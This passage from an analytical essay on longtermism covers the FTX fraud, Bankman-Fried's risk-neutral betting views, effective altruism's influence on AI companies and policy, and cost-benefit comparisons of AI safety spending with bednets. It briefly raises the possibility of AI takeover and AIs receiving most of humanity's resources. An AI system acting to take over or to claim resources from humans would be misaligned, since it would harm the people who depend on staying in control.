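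A careful consequentialist would still refuse, because a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war and would probably add more than one in a million to the risk of extinction, while a police search would kill nobody. But to reach that conclusion, the president must estimate those side effects correctly, under pressure and with bad information. Someone who regards mass killing as forbidden doesn't need the estimate. Footnote 38 is therefore a sound defence of what Greaves and MacAskill believe, but a much less reliable safeguard against a utilitarian who is confident in the numbers. MacAskill has said that he and Greaves wrote the paper for academic philosophers and didn't expect so many other people to read it.

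### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a self-described utilitarian who was very confident in his numbers. He founded FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. As a student he had planned to work on animal welfare. MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away, according to a Vox article quoted in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

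By 2022 Bankman-Fried was the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement. He told the New Yorker that he had never been interested in helping the global poor and that his "all-in commitment" was to longtermism. He set up the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects, and MacAskill and Beckstead were on its team.

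FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of customer deposits to Alameda while telling customers that their money was safe and separate from the company's own. *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how he had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

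A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, as Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

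### The double-or-nothing bet

Ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried on his podcast (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian" and said he felt very strongly that such a person should be neutral about risk. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

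Bankman-Fried said that the second Earth would have to be somewhere humanity could never have settled anyway, and that in real life he would ask how anyone knew this was the deal. But he was willing to accept it as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is up 22%. The chance of winning all ten and having 1,024 Earths is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840, and otherwise nothing is left. More rounds raise the expected value without limit and push the chance of having anything left towards zero.

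Professional gamblers avoid this kind of ruin with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of your money to stake if you want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the share is 2%. Constantin writes in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that FTX's founders believed in betting more than the Kelly criterion recommends. She argues that anyone looking for the ideas behind the fraud should examine these views about risk as well as effective altruism.

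Longtermism doesn't require such views. A 49% chance of losing everything is the kind of danger longtermists want to reduce, and Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion would, if anything, strengthen their case. The willingness to play comes from combining total utilitarianism with complete risk neutrality. Still, their central calculation also uses expected value, and in conversation Bankman-Fried accepted the fanaticism that they treat as a problem.

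Kaplan brought up the bet at sentencing, calling Bankman-Fried a man "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on earth, according to a court report that Cowen (2024) reproduces in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The remark fits how Bankman-Fried talked about risk, but unlike the thought experiment, his crime involved gambling with other people's money after promising them that he wouldn't.

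### What the evidence shows about motive

In the November 2022 Salon essay, Torres wrote of Bankman-Fried that longtermism "may have led him to believe that a little fraud" was acceptable for the greater cosmic good. The line under the headline drops the "may" and says that longtermism led to "fraud, corruption and disaster". MacAskill had already taken the opposite view on Twitter, writing that if Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", which had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years.

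The most direct evidence is Bankman-Fried's exchange of messages with the journalist Kelsey Piper shortly after the collapse. She asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and he said yes, or at least a lot of it. Daily Nous first took this as an admission that his effective altruism was largely fake. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Eden Lin pointed out that Piper had just reminded Bankman-Fried of an earlier conversation about doing unethical things for the greater good. On Lin's reading, Bankman-Fried had faked his respect for ordinary moral rules and may have been a sincere utilitarian throughout. Torres agreed, and cited a spokesperson who said Bankman-Fried deeply believed in effective altruism. Another commenter objected that Bankman-Fried had said in the earlier conversation that there must be some line, and that he didn't take this back in the messages.

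Lin's reading seems more natural, and it makes MacAskill's reply less reassuring. If Bankman-Fried believed in the goals and thought the rules were for show, he did abandon the movement's stated principles, but he may have done so by reasoning from its aims. The messages are still weak evidence, because they come from a man whose company had just collapsed and who, Kaplan later found, had repeatedly lied under oath.

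How he spent the money doesn't settle the question either. He used it for investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. Prosecutors said he wanted power and influence, but someone who hoped to save the world would want those too. His political interests included pandemic preparedness, and he told Cowen he was funding a group that lobbied for it. Property in the Bahamas is harder to explain as altruism. Repaying Alameda's lenders looks like what many fraudsters do to keep a failing business alive.

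Even if Bankman-Fried acted on principle, the principle need not have been longtermism. A utilitarian raising money for bednets or animal welfare could make the same argument for stealing it. Longtermism may add a reason to keep taking risks if it leads a donor to think that each extra billion does almost as much good as the last. Avram Hiller, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, recalled Bankman-Fried saying that his donations would do nearly as much good per dollar up to a trillion dollars, though Hiller couldn't find the source. The evidence fits Torres's suggestion that these ideas made fraud easier to excuse, but it doesn't establish that they caused the fraud. It also points more to risk-neutral utilitarianism than to concern for the far future.

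By the standard in footnote 38, the fraud was wrong both because it broke a serious rule and because Bankman-Fried had a harmless alternative, which was to run FTX honestly and give away the profits.

### What changed afterwards

The Future Fund's team resigned within days of the collapse. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its interview with Bankman-Fried, saying it had presented him as a positive example and no longer endorsed doing so. MacAskill wrote that if FTX had misused customer funds, and if goodwill from its association with his ideas had "laundered fraud", he was ashamed. That charge against the movement doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's motive, since he could have used its good name whether or not he believed in its ideas.

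The larger changes were to how the movement's charities were run. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired an outside law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. In 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also began turning its projects into independent organisations, and 80,000 Hours separated from it in 2025.

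Separate boards make it easier to question a major donor but do less to address the reasoning that Torres fears. By MacAskill's own account, effective altruists had warned one another against "ends justify the means" thinking for years before FTX failed, and the movement's largest donor ignored the warnings.

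## Does longtermism shape AI companies and AI policy?

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, complained that the press was giving more attention to Bankman-Fried's scandal than to what effective altruists were doing to AI research. Wired published her essay less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. She argued that rich donors fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, will wipe out humanity, but hope that a well-designed AGI would bring utopia. They therefore fund companies, university courses and research prizes devoted to "beneficial" AGI. In her account, researchers work on what gets funded, companies race to release larger models, and the models' biased, abusive and false output harms marginalised people.

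Gebru's best example is Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. It had raised $704 million, mostly from donors with ties to effective altruism: Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Her account of OpenAI is weaker. She notes that two of its early backers, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, had spoken at effective altruism conferences, and that Musk called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy". Neither fact shows why they funded OpenAI. Better evidence for her view is that Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

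Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later, and commercial money has far exceeded philanthropy ever since. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its largest private investors reportedly included venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). Effective altruists' money mattered most when few others would fund this work, and it explains much less about why the AI race continues. In parliamentary testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said the companies are driven by fear that someone else will get there first, the "desire to make tons of money" and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

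A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed with Gebru that investors' interests had captured safety research, but said the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the harms she describes. Her essay mentions longtermism only once, as a "more extreme offshoot" of effective altruism. A donor can fear AGI without caring much about the far future, so evidence that such donors shaped AI isn't by itself evidence that longtermism did.

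### The TESCREAL thesis

In April 2024 Gebru and Torres published a broader version of the argument in the journal First Monday, grouping seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists, whose community the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, try to reason better. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained at an event, recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that people such as Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements that naming each one had become unmanageable.

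In the paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that these values motivate much of the effort to build AGI and that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among its builders. The resulting systems, they say, harm marginalised groups and centralise power. On their account, the builders see AGI as the means to a shared utopia, and talk of "safety" helps them evade accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, rather than one system meant to do everything.

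The historical claim is strongest for transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. Bostrom's entry on "dysgenic pressures" shows that some eugenic concerns reached early writing on existential risk. But the premises of Greaves and MacAskill's case are about the size of the future, our power to affect it and the equal worth of later lives. A reader can accept all of them without wanting to enhance anyone, and an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true.

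Critics of the causal claim mostly object that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together people who oppose each other. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points to Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions an outsider would find strange, just as Republicans and Democrats would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant. But Brennan rejects Torres's habit of treating anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* more rudely accuses Gebru of portraying men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing in 2023 as left-wing futurists, compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out socialist and liberal transhumanists.

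Relations within the bundle have since worsened. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who wrote a cosmist manifesto, responded with an attack on effective altruists, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), which accused Coxon's "doomer" network of manipulating the media.

A defender of the thesis can answer that rivals often share a goal. Globaia, summarising the paper, stresses that not everyone close to these movements holds all of their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. This qualification is fairer to individuals, but it makes the causal claim harder to test, because an engineer could then count as serving an ideology without having heard of it.

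There is direct evidence for the narrower claim that one of the bundle's central figures, Yudkowsky, helped start the race he wanted to prevent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But the belief Yudkowsky passed on was that AGI was possible and enormously important, and that belief can now spread without a movement. Maréchal (2026) observes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that SpaceX used the promise of AGI to sell its shares. Investors could buy those shares without having any view about eugenics or the far future.

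### Funders and political influence

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers inside the field, had already raised the problem of power in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk rested on a "techno-utopian approach" that few people outside the field share, defined its central terms loosely, and could end up recommending dangerous measures. They wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy proposals. Cremer reported that they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish, and that one worry was that funders would cut off the pair and their institutions.

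Some effective altruists replied that the movement welcomes criticism, and in 2022 it held a contest with about $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques. But a contest doesn't change who controls the grants. FTX's collapse soon showed how much depended on one donor. Crary notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a 2023 essay for Radical Philosophy, that the FTX Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill had ties to the fund and both recipients.

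Alice Crary objects mainly to effective altruists' method of comparing amounts of wellbeing from a detached point of view. She argues that nobody can understand an injustice such as racism that way, because understanding it requires knowing its history and the institutions that keep it going. In her view, people who use the method will therefore favour remedies that leave those institutions alone. When Ord and MacAskill discuss climate change, for example, they consider clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, but not deeper social change. Crary thinks this tendency explains longtermism's popularity with billionaires better than the quality of its arguments does.

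Effective altruists answer that they could in principle evaluate social movements or borrow qualitative methods from sociology. Crary replies that their detached standpoint rules this out. That seems too strong, since a funder could study what past civil-rights campaigns achieved and support similar ones. Her explanation of why longtermism attracted money is more persuasive than her argument that its reasoning fails.

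Balwit put all longtermist giving at roughly $200 million a year in 2021. A summary of Making Sense's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), a podcast conversation with MacAskill, puts funding for effective altruism as a whole at about $2 billion a year, 50% more than a year earlier. Much of that money goes to causes unrelated to the far future. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health still gets much more money than AI.

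Anthropic's share sale could change the balance. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At a market value of about $1 trillion, the 5% alone would be worth $50 billion, or 25 years of the effective altruism movement's current giving. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to longtermist work. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

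People also move between the funders and the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A job like that may influence AI more directly than a grant does.

Effective altruists have gained more attention than control over policy in Washington. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes critics who fear that the movement's tech funders want safety rules that would shield leading AI firms from competition. The economist Robin Hanson told Politico that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many. Yet President Trump rejected an international slowdown in September 2026, even after Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had loudly warned about AI.

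### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Of the leading AI companies, OpenAI seemed the most likely to be controlled by effective altruists, because a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity governed it and two of the four directors who removed Altman had links to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures.

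The directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed their "religion" of effective altruism. The *WSJ* (2023) called the movement "insular and multifaceted" that week. Some effective altruists accepted the connection. For example, a forum comment on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* lists the "terribly executed attempt to oust Altman" among the mistakes of AI safety leaders.

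Later accounts attribute Altman's firing mainly to distrust. Summarizing an outside law firm's review in March 2024, OpenAI said the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In a podcast that May, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four directors, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

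Beliefs about AI may still have affected how much the directors were willing to risk. Sutskever also testified that when executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. But none of these accounts depends on the directors' concern for the welfare of people in the far future. Altman was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees and a major investor had more power than the directors, whatever the directors believed.

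### Attacks from both sides

Gebru and Crary attack effective altruism from the left. Others attack it for holding AI back. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen called "existential risk" one of the names for a long campaign against technology. Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company that sells AI systems to the US military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), he called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its believers to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025).

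By September 2026, opposition to effective altruism was close to an official US government position. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The article also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Few Americans are effective altruists, so most of those who see this risk must be outside the movement, though its warnings may have influenced them.

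Four days after Sankar's essay appeared, Torres (2026) attacked the movement for the opposite reason in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its share sale would send billions of dollars to the movement.

Sankar and Torres can both be right about what effective altruists have done, because some of them helped build Anthropic and others campaign for limits on AI. Anthropic itself tries to do both. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which its commercial success pushes rivals to compete on safety too. But effective altruists are not a single movement with a single plan. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI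 safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

Anthropic's leaders play down its connection to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, whom eNCA describes as a key figure in the movement's early days, now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. She is married to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and couldn't be trusted, and that many early staff came from effective altruism. Torres therefore has good grounds for saying that the movement shaped Anthropic, but it is an exaggeration to call a public company with more than 5,000 employees "basically an EA organization."

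Some of the harshest criticism now comes from people who share the fear of AI. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that activists who wanted to slow AI have only sped it up. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the effective altruism movement is also too willing to hand the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expands on that criticism in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). If AIs could turn resources into more happiness than humans can, total utilitarianism would favour giving the resources to them. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources and gives the rest to AIs.

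This is the most direct link anyone has drawn between longtermist philosophy and a danger from AI companies, because it depends on the same digital minds that populate Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenarios. The evidence about what employees would do is weak. Hendrycks relies on their personal ties to effective altruism and on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction caused by morally superior AI. He acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse it.

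### The case for AI safety without longtermism

Many defenders say the dispute over AI isn't about longtermism at all. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalists, argued in 2022 that people who think AI might kill them and everyone they know don't need a theory about distant generations to want to prevent it. Brennan agrees that the real disagreement is over facts and writes that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

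In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death. They conclude that this alone would justify far more government spending on preventing catastrophes than there is now, though less than strong longtermism would require.

This rough calculation uses Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, though they don't make it themselves. With those inputs, $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100. In the next table, $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, and only the size of the risk changes.

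| Assumed risk of AI catastrophe | Living people saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 0.008 | about a third |
| 0.31% | 0.025 | equal |
| 5% (median in the survey of AI researchers) | 0.4 | 16 times |
| 10% (Ord) | 0.8 | 32 times |

So Brennan is right for anyone who puts the risk well above 0.3%, but not for a donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, because that donor's choice between AI safety and bednets depends on whether future people count.

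A government faces an easier test. Even if the risk is only 0.1%, spending $1 billion would save an expected 3,400 of about 340 million Americans, at roughly $300,000 each. US agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved.

These figures favor AI safety in some ways. They count every catastrophe as killing everyone alive today, but humanity might survive an AI takeover, and many of those people will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Bednets also mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. And if $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, the break-even point would rise to about 3%.

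Longtermism makes a larger difference to how much a donor should spend. At a 5% risk, someone who counts only living people should switch back to bednets once the next dollar for AI safety does less than a sixteenth as much good as the first. Someone who counts 10¹⁴ future lives should keep funding AI safety until the next dollar does less than 1/200,000 as much good as the first.
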